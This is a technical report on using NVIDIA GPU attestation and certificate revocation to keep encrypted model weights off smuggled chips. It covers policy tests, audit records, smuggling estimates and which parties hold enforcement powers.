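Reloading a 700-gigabyte model at an assumed 5 gigabytes a second takes 140 seconds. One reload a day would take the model offline for 0.16% of the time, and one an hour for 3.9%. Reloading can take longer in confidential mode, which NVIDIA notes reduces the bandwidth between CPU and GPU. A customer that can afford a second server can keep the model available by reloading the two in turn.

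### New keys for new model versions

If a model's owner encrypts each version with a new key, a revoked GPU that is running version 3 never gets the key to version 4. The owner has to encrypt and distribute the new weights anyway, so this adds little work, and no customer has to accept a lease.

The revoked GPU can keep running version 3, though. If the owner publishes a new version every three months, the GPU may miss an update within three months but otherwise carry on. Key rotation therefore suits owners whose models lose value quickly. It works better combined with a lease, which also ends access to the old version.

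### Shutting down the virtual machine

Shutting down the virtual machine removes the weights most completely, because they exist unencrypted only in protected CPU and GPU memory and in temporary storage that NVIDIA's design cleans up at shutdown. The machine then needs a new key release to start again. But NVIDIA allows the software to keep a copy of the weights in encrypted storage inside the guest if policy permits, so the owner should ensure that a restarted machine can't unlock that copy without a new check.

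In NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the platform operator can restart, delete or replace the workload, and in the virtual-machine edition it can also relaunch the whole confidential virtual machine. The model owner cannot shut the workload down remotely in this design and must rely on its own software inside the virtual machine. A cloud company that discovers smuggled GPUs in its own data centre might shut the workload down on request, but an operator that bought its GPUs from a smuggler won't.

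That software could disable the GPU by turning off its "ready state", a setting that the driver checks before it accepts work. In its operations guide, NVIDIA warns administrators not to turn the setting off after attestation, because the driver then fails to load until the entire virtual machine is reset. But NVIDIA doesn't describe what happens to a model already in memory, so the lease program should also end the model's process.

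Anyone with administrator rights in the virtual machine can turn the setting on with a single command, so it does not prove that a GPU passed attestation. Google Cloud tells its customers to run that command after each reboot.

Some early systems eventually had to restart even if no one required it. In the February 2024 release for the H100, software couldn't replace the session key that encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU, and each transfer used up part of a limited supply of counter values. When the supply ran out, the application crashed and the operator had to restart the virtual machine, which would have led to a new key request. This isn't a reliable time limit for a model owner, because the timing depends on how much data crosses the link. A server that loads its weights once and then exchanges short prompts and answers uses the supply slowly.

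## Testing that a revoked chip is refused

A model owner can easily check that a healthy GPU gets the decryption key, but checking that a revoked one is refused is harder because the owner rarely has a revoked GPU to test with. Only NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate, and doing so would spoil an expensive chip. NVIDIA could put a test GPU on hold for a day and then lift the hold, but its attestation guides describe no way to request this.

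The owner can test the parts of the checkpoint separately instead. The release policy evaluates only the verifier's claims, so the owner can give it claims that describe a revoked GPU. The verifier gets revocation status from an OCSP reply, so the owner can point it at a test server that returns a revoked status. The owner can also block the network to check whether the whole system withholds the key when it gets no status. NVIDIA's list of test preparations includes a non-sensitive sample key, which keeps a failed test from exposing the weights.

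### Running edited claims through the policy

The simplest test needs only healthy GPUs. NVIDIA's `nvattest` tool can print a server's claims as JSON, a plain-text data format. The owner saves the list of claims and edits one copy for each case. For a revoked GPU, the owner changes `x-nvidia-cert-status` and `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` to "revoked" in the fields for that GPU's own certificate chain. Open Policy Agent's command-line program then evaluates the policy:

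```
opa eval --v0-compatible --data policy.rego \
  --input revoked.json "data.policy.nv_match"
```

The eight-GPU certificate policy given earlier should return `true` for the original claims and `false` for the edited copy. The `--v0-compatible` option lets current versions of the program read the older Rego syntax in NVIDIA's examples.

This test bypasses the key-release service, so the owner should also send the service an edited token and a mixture of tokens from two requests. The service should reject the edited token because editing breaks the signature, and the mixture because the digests in the overall token would not match the devices' claims.

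Testing with edited claims requires guessing what a verifier returns for a revoked GPU. NRAS may return error code 5002 with no usable claims, so the owner should also test an empty list and an error. According to NVIDIA's release notes, until October 2024 NRAS sometimes returned a failing device's error token under the wrong name, such as `gpu3` when software expected `gpu-3`. A policy that looked up devices by name could have missed the failing device, and a test that edited a healthy token would not have revealed the problem.

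Some servers also contain NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* gives them the same certificate fields, so the owner should test a revoked switch too.

### Intel's sample with one failing GPU

Intel publishes a sample result for two GPUs. `GPU-0` passes every check, but `GPU-1` has a `measres` value of "comparison-fail", and its driver and VBIOS versions don't match their reference manifests. The overall result is `false`, so a policy that requires a successful overall result refuses the server.

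Both GPUs nevertheless have a certificate status of "valid", an OCSP status of "good" and no hold warning. The policy needs to test measurements as well as certificates, because otherwise the owner would release the key to a server with a GPU whose measurements had failed.

For version 3 claims, NVIDIA lists "success" and "fail" as the possible values of `measres`, and lists "comparison-fail" only for version 1. Intel's sample uses the version 3 format but contains "comparison-fail". A policy that refused only "fail" would accept `GPU-1`, so the condition should be `measres == "success"`.

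Intel suggests that a relying party inspect each device's result and decide whether to quarantine the failing GPU. That is useful for maintenance, but the owner shouldn't release the key if only `GPU-0` passes, since the key goes to the virtual machine, which can use both GPUs. Before the owner releases the key, the operator would have to remove `GPU-1` and attest the machine again.

To turn the sample into a revocation test, the owner can restore `GPU-1`'s measurement and version fields to passing values and set both certificate fields to "revoked". Two copies are useful, one with an overall result of `false` and one with `true`, because NVIDIA's claims reference doesn't specify which failures make the overall result false. A policy that reads only the overall result will release the key for the `true` copy. Intel's example for validating attestation reports refuses both copies because it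 requires a "valid" certificate for every GPU.

### Giving the verifier a bad status

The owner can also test the verifier on a machine without a GPU by having NVIDIA's `nvattest` check saved evidence and send its status queries to a test server.

That server can't return a valid "revoked" reply, because the owner doesn't have a signing key that the verifier trusts. It can still test the unmodified software in three ways. If it returns a "good" reply signed with its own key, the verifier should reject the signature. If it returns a genuine "good" reply saved from an earlier query, the verifier should reject it because it lacks the new nonce. If it returns an error, the GPU should be left without a status.

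To test a "revoked" reply, the owner can change a copy of NVIDIA's open-source Python kit so that it trusts the test server. The server can then report the GPU's certificate as revoked, on hold or unknown. The altered copy must stay out of production, because anyone with the test server's key could make it accept a revoked GPU.

NVIDIA's list of return codes for the software behind `nvattest` includes `NVAT_RC_OCSP_STATUS_NOT_GOOD`, `NVAT_RC_OCSP_SERVER_ERROR` and `NVAT_RC_OCSP_INVALID_RESPONSE`. Judging by their names, these would let a tester distinguish a bad status from an unavailable server or an invalid reply.

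NVIDIA's live server also allows a partial test. A company with access to a pre-release driver can install it and trace the hold on its manifest through the verifier, the policy and the logs. This tests the driver's certificate fields but not the GPU's.

To simulate an outage with a local verifier, the owner can block the connection to the OCSP server. With NRAS, the owner has to block NRAS itself, because the owner can't interrupt NVIDIA's internal status query. The owner should run the test with an empty cache and again with a stored "good" reply. The owner should also test with a firewall that silently discards traffic, because a long timeout can expose faults that an immediate error doesn't.

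### Expected results

The results below assume the certificate policy given earlier and NVIDIA's default verification settings, with one extra condition for expired manifests.

| Case | How to create it | What the verifier should report | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Attest a healthy eight-GPU server | Certificate "valid", OCSP "good", no warning | Release |
| Revoked | Edit the claims, or use the altered test verifier | "Revoked" in both fields, or an error such as NRAS code 5002 | Withhold |
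| On hold | Edit the claims, or use the altered test verifier | OCSP "revoked", with a hold reason and a warning, or an error | Withhold |
| Unknown | Edit the claims, or use the altered test verifier | Certificate "invalid" and OCSP "unknown", or NRAS code 5003 | Withhold |
| No reply | Block the status service | An error, or claims with no status | Withhold, unless the owner accepts stored replies and has a valid one |
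| Expired collateral | Edit the claims, or set a test machine's clock forward | Certificate "expired", or an error | Withhold |
| One revoked GPU among eight | Edit one GPU's claims | Seven "good" results and one "revoked", or an error | Withhold from the whole server |

Expired collateral needs the extra condition because the earlier policy reads only the GPU's own certificate chain. If the owner changes only the driver manifest's certificate status to "expired", the policy still returns `true`. NVIDIA's software should catch the fault itself at its default settings, but the policy wouldn't catch it if someone had relaxed those settings. These lines, placed inside the `every` block, close the gap:

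```rego
gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-cert-chain"]["x-nvidia-cert-status"] == "valid"
gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-cert-chain"]["x-nvidia-cert-status"] == "valid"
```

The clock test can exercise the verifier's own check. In Intel's sample, the VBIOS manifest's certificate expires on 17 October 2027 and the driver manifest's on 8 December 2027, so a test machine with its clock set to January 2028 should reject both. The machine may also reject connections to NVIDIA's servers and their OCSP replies, so the tester needs to find out which check failed.

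### The tests in NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's validation template for the Kubernetes edition names five tests that must fail closed:

- The operator modifies the guest image.
- A GPU is outside confidential mode.
- The attestation collateral has expired.
- The job uses the wrong RuntimeClass, the Kubernetes setting that selects the software to launch it. A wrong choice could start the job outside a confidential virtual machine.
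- Someone tries to open a shell in the running job with the command `kubectl exec`.

None of the five uses a revoked certificate. Elsewhere in the architecture, the verifier must reject "revoked collateral", NVIDIA's operating runbook covers collateral "expiry or revocation", and NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires expiry and revocation handling for reference values. But the acceptance tests in the same appendix as the runbook cover only "expired or missing" collateral. A tester could satisfy those tests by removing a driver manifest, without testing a GPU's certificate status.

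NVIDIA's edition for plain virtual machines has the same gap. Its validation template lists only successful outcomes, such as a machine that boots and receives the test key. Other parts of the edition include negative acceptance tests, but none uses a revoked GPU. *Limitations and Open Questions* (2026), a chapter of NVIDIA's Kubernetes edition, doesn't mention the omission and refers readers to another page for the limits of Confidential Containers.

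NVIDIA requires the verifier to reject revoked certificates but publishes no acceptance test that would show whether it does. A deployment whose release policy ignored the GPU's rating could pass all five tests, because the CPU's measurements could reveal the modified image, the launch software could refuse a GPU outside confidential mode, and a tester could use expired CPU collateral.

The owner should add the revocation cases to the tests that NVIDIA already requires after any update to the verifier or key-release service. Running them on a schedule is also useful, because NVIDIA can change NRAS without the owner updating anything, as it did with held driver manifests in December 2024.

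Researchers have published attacks that break the hardware some attestation systems rely on, so a checkpoint that passes every test can still accept false evidence.

### Matching the result to the GPU that will hold the weights

A result can be genuine and recent but describe the wrong GPU. Suppose an operator has a lawfully bought GPU in one server and a revoked GPU in another. The server with the revoked GPU requests the key, and the operator passes the verifier's nonce to the lawful GPU, which signs a valid report. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because it only shows that the report is new. If the key-release service accepts the result, the weights end up on the revoked GPU.

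The approved software in the confidential virtual machine can prevent this by collecting the report from the same GPU it set up its encrypted session with. The model owner can then confirm from the CPU's attestation that the approved software is running. In NVIDIA's virtual-machine edition, the CPU evidence, GPU evidence and guest measurements all use one nonce. This ties them to the same request, but a shared nonce alone doesn't prove they came from the same machine.

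Composite attestation likewise puts the CPU and GPU evidence in one request. Intel also offers GPU-only attestation, so the owner should test that the key-release service refuses a GPU-only token. Another useful test combines a CPU report from one server with GPU reports from another. If the service releases the key, it relies entirely on the software in the virtual machine to check that the CPU and GPUs are in the same server.

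Intel's sample composite token has no field that shows whether the CPU and GPUs belong together. The May 2026 Internet-Draft by Kostal and colleagues would add one, `ear_all_submods_bound`, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". The field is optional, and the draft doesn't specify how a verifier should determine its value. A policy should require the text "true", because a test that rejected only "false" would accept "unknown".

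The draft also adopts "all-or-nothing" trust, in which the relying party releases a secret only if every component passes and is bound to the others. One revoked GPU among eight would block the key. The result describes the machine only as it was when the evidence was collected, so the draft treats adding a GPU later as a breach that the platform must block. A test of this rule would attach another GPU to a running machine and confirm that the platform refuses it.

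The design doesn't suit every large model, because it assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. Models too large for one GPU often depend on those links.

For revocation, the draft's main improvement is a separate status for each certificate in the GPU's chain. An owner could see whether NVIDIA had revoked one GPU or an authority above it, which the version 3 claims don't show. Policy writers should still wait for real tokens, because the draft defines a field called `ocsp_crl_status` but its sample token uses `ocsp_status`. A policy based on the definition would refuse the sample. The sample token also lasts eight hours, compared with five minutes for Intel's, so a newly revoked GPU could use an old result for much longer.

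### An evaluation on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes an attempt to join CPU and GPU attestation on real hardware. The security company, based in Athens, used early-access Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs. Intel's composite attestation didn't work there at the time because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the two checks by hand:

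1. The client sends a nonce. The server inside the virtual machine creates a certificate and returns a CPU report containing the nonce and a hash of that certificate.
2. The client verifies the report, compares the measurements with known values and checks the certificate against the hash.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
4. The server attests the GPU, and the client checks the resulting token with NRAS and applies its policy.
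5. The client uploads the workload through the same server.

The certificate connects the steps, so the client knows that the GPU result came from the virtual machine it has just checked. But the server generates the GPU nonce itself, so the client relies on the software in the virtual machine to provide a fresh report from the right GPU.

The main attestation steps worked as expected, but CENSUS found several weaknesses. The GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but doesn't show that the driver is trustworthy, so the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver. Google doesn't publish the source code of the virtual machine's firmware, which limits what outsiders can verify. CENSUS reported a non-malicious bug to Intel and advised clients to compare Intel's token with the original CPU report. The virtual machine crashed with a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified.

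CENSUS also compared two ways to manage a disk-encryption key. An external key-release service can later refuse to release the key, whereas nobody outside the virtual machine can revoke a key that the machine generated and sealed for itself. This supports keeping the key with the model owner. The evaluation's findings don't include a test with a revoked certificate, so they show that the two checks can be joined but not whether a revoked GPU would be refused.

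### Records that an auditor needs

An auditor needs records of both refusals and releases. A log with no refusals could mean that no revoked GPU requested a key, or that the check was broken. NVIDIA's template sends the key-release service's attestation logs, which exclude prompts, answers and other payload data, to a security-monitoring system. NVIDIA's operations guide and its appendix on component interfaces list most of the fields an auditor would want, but not the GPU's identity.

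| Record | In NVIDIA's lists? | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time, request ID and key ID | Yes | When someone requested which key |
| Decision: release, deny or dependency error | Yes | Whether the service refused the machine or suffered an outage |
| Policy version and verifier identity | Yes | Which rules applied and who checked the evidence |
| Failure reason | Yes | Why the service withheld the key, if the reason is specific enough |
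| `ueid` and certificate serial number for each GPU | No | Whether the same GPU got a key before or after a refusal |
| Signed token and OCSP reply | No | Whether the logged reason matches the verifier's result and NVIDIA's status |

An auditor who has the certificates of a GPU and its issuers can query NVIDIA's OCSP service directly. If NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's certificate, the reply includes the revocation time. The auditor can search the log for keys released to that GPU after that time. A release a few minutes after revocation might reflect a cached reply, but one a week later would suggest that the revocation check had failed.

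The owner can also schedule test requests that should fail and confirm that each leaves a refusal in the log. If the key-release service runs on the customer's premises, the owner should receive a copy of the log as the service writes it. Otherwise, the operator of a revoked GPU might be able to delete the record that it received a key.

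## Which chips and workloads would need a key at all

A key-release service can refuse only a machine that asks it for a key. For a revoked certificate to stop a GPU from doing something, four conditions have to hold:

- The workload uses weights or data that someone else has encrypted.
- The owner of those weights or data demands attestation of the GPU, and not just of the CPU.
- The GPU supports attestation.
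- The GPU is running in confidential mode.

Each condition leaves fewer chips for the checkpoint to affect. A GPU that fails either of the last two gets no key even with a valid certificate, so revocation changes the outcome only for a chip that would otherwise have passed.

### Five workloads

| Workload | Who holds the key | Would a revoked chip meet a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on a customer's servers | The model owner | Yes, if the owner demands GPU attestation and its policy tests the certificate |
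| Closed model served from its owner's cloud | The model owner, for its own machines | No, because the customer needs no GPU |
| Open-weight model | Nobody | No |
| Training one's own model | The operator, if anyone | No |
| Processing another party's confidential data | The data's owner | Yes, if that owner demands GPU attestation and tests the certificate |

The checkpoint best fits frontier models that run on a customer's own infrastructure. AI labs face requests from customers who insist on this arrangement, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). Under the standard, the Weight Custody Manifest from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, a key broker checks revocation status, signatures and freshness before it releases a key. The standard is still a developer preview. All 91 cases in its public test suite use synthetic certificates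 and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so passing them doesn't show how a broker treats a real GPU.

Other vendors now sell products for the same purpose. VAST Data announced a system that keeps a model's keys in the model maker's trust domain while the model runs in a customer's data centre. Fortanix (2026) advertises a way to run frontier labs' proprietary models on customers' premises, even without a network connection. Neither announcement gives the number of customers.

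When a company serves a closed model from its own cloud, customers don't need their own GPUs to use it. Someone with smuggled GPUs could use the model from a laptop if the company accepted them as a customer. Most people use the leading models through the developer's cloud or another company's. Epoch AI's table of models lists both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as "API access".

Confidential computing can be used here too, but mainly to reassure the customer. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says its Model Vault service uses the technique so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customers' data (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). A revoked certificate would matter only if Cohere's supplier had acquired a diverted chip.

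Running an open-weight model requires no key, because its maker publishes the weights for anyone to download. A company that trains its own model does not need one either, since it produces the weights itself. It could also fine-tune an open model on a revoked GPU without a key.

The last workload resembles the first, except that the key protects data instead of model weights. NVIDIA lists data clean rooms, where companies process sensitive data in a protected environment, among the uses of its confidential containers. CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, describes attestation services that let a customer's key-management system require valid evidence before it decrypts anything. A hospital could use such a system to keep patient records off revoked chips. But the data's owner sets the rule, and a Chinese company that knowingly rents smuggled chips from a Chinese data centre has little reason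 to exclude those chips.

### How many chips smugglers have diverted

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

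Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, which came to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in the Chinese resale market by the volume each sells, which gave about 700,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

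NVIDIA issues certificates to individual chips, so a checkpoint needs a count of chips rather than a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips, with an interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, a practice US rules generally allow.

Other evidence also points to large numbers, though the estimates differ. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' reported stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

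The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of the restricted NVIDIA hardware in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that into 1.5 million B200s or about 2.1 million H200s, using each chip's rated power. SemiAnalysis didn't publish a chip count. If its figure includes power for cooling and the rest of the server, the number of chips would be lower.

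NVIDIA disputes that the problem is large. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the company put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called it a nonfactor. It also counted tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries. Half a percent of, say, 20 million would be 100,000 chips, and court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors know about. NVIDIA's percentage and Epoch AI's estimate are therefore closer than they look.

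### What the diverted chips do

The best-known reported use is training. A senior US official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official didn't say how the government knew.

The news site The Information had published a similar account in December 2025, based on unnamed sources. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went to data centres in countries that permitted their sale, and after the servers passed inspection, they were dismantled and shipped to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that there were thousands of chips.

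Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claimed in a social media post that traces in published weights show four Chinese labs built their newest models on Blackwells. His claim deserves little weight until someone else reproduces his analysis.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in government records that Chinese universities and research institutes also procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) cites officials who link diverted technology to Russian military AI and to surveillance systems.

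None of these accounts describes a diverted chip running a closed model under licence from the model's owner. Journalists might not notice such a case, since it would look like ordinary commercial use. But operators would not need a key from a foreign company for any of the uses that journalists do describe.

### Which chips can attest, and how many do

Most diverted chips belong to generations that support attestation. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers list the H100 and H200 from the Hopper generation, and the B200 and RTX Pro 6000 from the Blackwell generation. The older A100 is on neither NVIDIA's list nor Intel's.

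Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers, with A100s making up most of the rest, and that Hoppers and Blackwells had roughly equal shares in 2025. If all the 2025 chips could attest, about 94% of the chips smuggled over the two years could. CNAS assumed more A100s in 2024, which lowers the figure to 88%.

The H800 and B300 are harder to classify because NVIDIA's list doesn't mention them. The H800 is a Hopper variant that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, and Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers containing H800s to a Shanghai company, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. NVIDIA has benchmarked confidential computing on a B300 server, so the B300's omission probably means that NVIDIA hadn't yet validated it for this product.

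NVIDIA's design also requires particular CPUs in the server: AMD's Milan or Genoa, or Intel's Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids. The operator must set every GPU on the machine to confidential mode, so he can't reserve one for an encrypted model and leave the other seven unchanged. An operator who badly wanted a licensed model could meet both requirements, but a server bought for training may not meet them.

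No published count shows how many GPUs run in confidential mode, but the available evidence suggests the market is at an early stage. CoreWeave has announced only that it "intends to extend" confidential computing across its CPUs and GPUs, beginning with selected machines. In a Fortanix survey, half of the AI leaders said they could fully verify that their data was protected during inference. Fortanix sells that protection, and its survey measured what managers believe about their systems, not how many GPUs they run in confidential mode.

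### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying the five factors below gives a rough idea of the checkpoint's reach. Two are based on published estimates, and the other three are assumptions chosen only to show how the result changes with them.

| Factor | Central value | Range tried | Chips refused across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 466,000 (Epoch AI's median) | 211,000 to 1,086,000 | 1,300 to 6,800 |
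| Share whose operators want to use someone else's encrypted weights or data | 2% (assumed) | 0.5% to 10% | 730 to 14,700 |
| Share of those where the owner demands GPU attestation | 50% (assumed) | 25% to 90% | 1,500 to 5,300 |
| Share of those that support attestation | 90% (from the estimates above) | 88% to 94% | 2,900 to 3,100 |
| Share of those in servers that can run confidential mode | 70% (assumed) | 50% to 90% | 2,100 to 3,800 |

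With the central values, the calculation is:

466,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 2,900 chips

That is about 0.6% of the diverted chips. In the last column, one factor changes at a time while the others stay at their central values. Setting every factor to its lowest value gives about 120 chips, and setting every factor to its highest gives about 83,000, or 7.6% of the larger total.

The share of chips the checkpoint would reach depends most on how many operators want encrypted weights or data, which is also the factor with the least evidence. Hardware support barely matters, because even if every diverted A100 disappeared and NVIDIA's next chips all supported attestation, that share would rise only slightly.

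The calculation also assumes that NVIDIA has revoked every diverted chip and that every release policy tests for revocation. If NVIDIA revoked only a quarter of those chips, in line with Epoch AI's assumption about how much diversion is discovered, the central result would fall to about 730.

NVIDIA could probably identify some of these chips from public records. The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers to Chinese companies by matching serial numbers in regulatory filings with the manufacturers' records, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. NVIDIA would still have to work out which GPUs were in each server. The same report says NVIDIA plans to require overseas buyers to use software that tracks its chips' locations, which could raise the share it detects.

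### What a refused operator loses

An operator who can't get the key to a closed model can download an open-weight one. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

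In April, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a closed model that scored 158.2. An operator who was refused GPT-5.5 would then have to use a model about 7 points worse. In a few months he could expect to download an open model as good as GPT-5.5, but by then there would be a better closed model, so he would stay behind by a similar margin.

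Four months may be too low. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so a gap of that size in points can represent a longer period of work. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

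The loss may be smaller for everyday commercial work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that account for Anthropic's revenue.

All these comparisons assume that the refused model was the best one available. A closed model that its owner licenses for customers' servers may be weaker than the one it serves from its own cloud. If so, an open model might already match the licensed model. An index of general ability also can't show whether a company that loses access to a specialised product, such as an encrypted speech model, would find a good open substitute.

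### The case for a narrow checkpoint

Supporters can argue that the checkpoint is worthwhile even if it affects few chips. A lag of several months has value, especially in dangerous fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the gap between open and closed models in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. On this view, keeping licensed frontier weights off a few thousand diverted chips is useful if those chips would have done the most sensitive work.

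The checkpoint is also harder to fool than an inspection, because it relies on an identity key that is burned into the GPU and can't be moved like a label. Tom's Hardware reports that in the largest US case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used substitute servers and moved identification labels between machines to pass audits.

Revocation could also lower the resale value of smuggled chips that are never used for work requiring a key. A buyer can check a chip's certificate before paying, but he can't know whether NVIDIA will revoke it later. If he might eventually want to run licensed models, he should pay less for any smuggled chip, even one that hasn't been revoked. Lower prices would leave smugglers with less profit for the same risk.

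Existing prices suggest that this discount would be small. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported case, about 2,000 H100s that cost roughly $50 million resold for $103 million. A buyer who expects one hour in fifty of a chip's work to need a key, and who values every hour equally, would pay about 2% less, which is small compared with a premium of 50% to 100%. A buyer who wanted the chip mainly for licensed models would demand a much larger discount or buy elsewhere.

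Demand for the A100 also suggests that buyers have plenty of work that needs no key. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with these five-year-old chips have tripled in price, although the A100 isn't on the lists of GPUs that can attest. The price reports don't isolate the effect of attestation, and there is no publicly known revocation of a smuggled GPU whose effect on prices could be measured.

The case for the checkpoint would be stronger if more closed models moved onto customers' servers, as OPAQUE, VAST Data and Fortanix expect. If one in ten diverted chips would otherwise run such a model, and the other central values stayed the same, the checkpoint would refuse about 14,700 chips instead of 2,900. Buyers would then have more reason to ask whether a chip might be revoked.

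## Whether model owners would become the enforcers

A model owner would hold only some of the powers needed to enforce a revocation. Those powers are deciding that a chip is revoked, publishing that status, checking it when a machine requests a key, refusing the key, and making exceptions. Which of them the owner holds would depend on who runs the verifier and the key-release service. If a revoked GPU can't get a key, its operator will probably complain to the model owner, because its contract is with the owner, even though the owner may have had little to do with the refusal.

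### Who holds the five powers

| Power | Owner's key service with NRAS | Owner's key service with Intel Trust Authority | Key service run by a cloud or software provider | Owner's key service, customer's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a chip is revoked | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Publishing the status | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, though the customer may store copies |
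| Checking the status | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, or Intel with its local verifier | NVIDIA, Intel or the provider | The customer |
| Refusing the key | The owner | The owner | The provider, under the owner's policy | The owner, relying on the customer's result |
| Making exceptions | The owner | The owner | The owner, and anyone at the provider who can edit the policy | The owner, and in practice the customer |

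NVIDIA decides which chips to revoke and publishes the revocations in every arrangement, but who can make exceptions varies. When a provider runs the key service, a model owner should ask who has that power. Fortanix says its product releases keys automatically once attestation succeeds, with "no human in the loop and no operator override possible". If so, nobody could approve a revoked GPU without first changing the policy. This is a vendor's description of its own product, so an owner should still ask who can edit that policy.

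A customer that runs the verifier can in effect grant itself an exception by altering the result, without telling anyone.

Intel calls its service a "neutral third-party verifier", meaning that it is independent of the cloud companies whose machines it checks. It isn't independent of NVIDIA in determining whether a GPU is revoked. Intel also offers customers an audit report for each token, with evidence that the services that produced the token ran the expected code inside protected enclaves. The report could show a customer with a disputed GPU that Intel handled the request properly, but not whether NVIDIA had good grounds for the revocation.

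A model owner's customers could also refuse to use revoked chips. According to the company's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the encrypted version of Cohere's Model Vault service uses Intel Trust Authority as its verifier, and the remote party can check the result before sending any data. If Cohere's supplier had used a revoked GPU, the customer could refuse to send Cohere its prompts.

### The key-release authority in NVIDIA's architecture

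In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the model owner, which NVIDIA calls the model provider, controls both the encrypted model and the keys that decrypt it, according to NVIDIA's *Conclusion*.

NVIDIA's trust model for the architecture lists seven parties, including a separate key-release authority that controls the reference values, the verifier's policy, the key-release policy and the system that stores the keys. The list also gives the model provider control of the "model-key policy", so two parties appear to control the rules for releasing a key. The edition for plain virtual machines is clearer, because the model provider defines the policy and a key-management authority implements it (NVIDIA).

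The supplier of the confidential-computing software also has a role, since NVIDIA trusts it to enforce key release correctly. In the virtual-machine edition, though, the supplier doesn't get production keys unless it explicitly runs a trusted key-release service. NVIDIA's template for recording a validated deployment assigns the key-release layer to the software supplier and the key-release authority, and lists the model provider beside the workload image and model encryption.

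An owner could therefore unknowingly lose control over how revoked GPUs are handled. NVIDIA lists "expiry and revocation handling" among the requirements for reference values, which belong to the key-release authority. If an owner specifies which software image may run its model but leaves the hardware rules to the authority, the authority would decide what happens to a GPU on hold, and the owner might not find out until a customer complains. An owner that hires such an authority should settle in the contract who decides about revoked and held GPUs, who can make an exception, and how quickly the authority must report a refusal.

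### The power to withhold the key

Model owners would arguably become the enforcers because NVIDIA can revoke a chip's certificate but can't stop the chip from computing or make another company withhold anything from it. Whether a revoked GPU receives a model's key therefore depends on the owner's policy. An owner that requires a "good" certificate status would refuse the request, but one that checks only the CPU may release the key.

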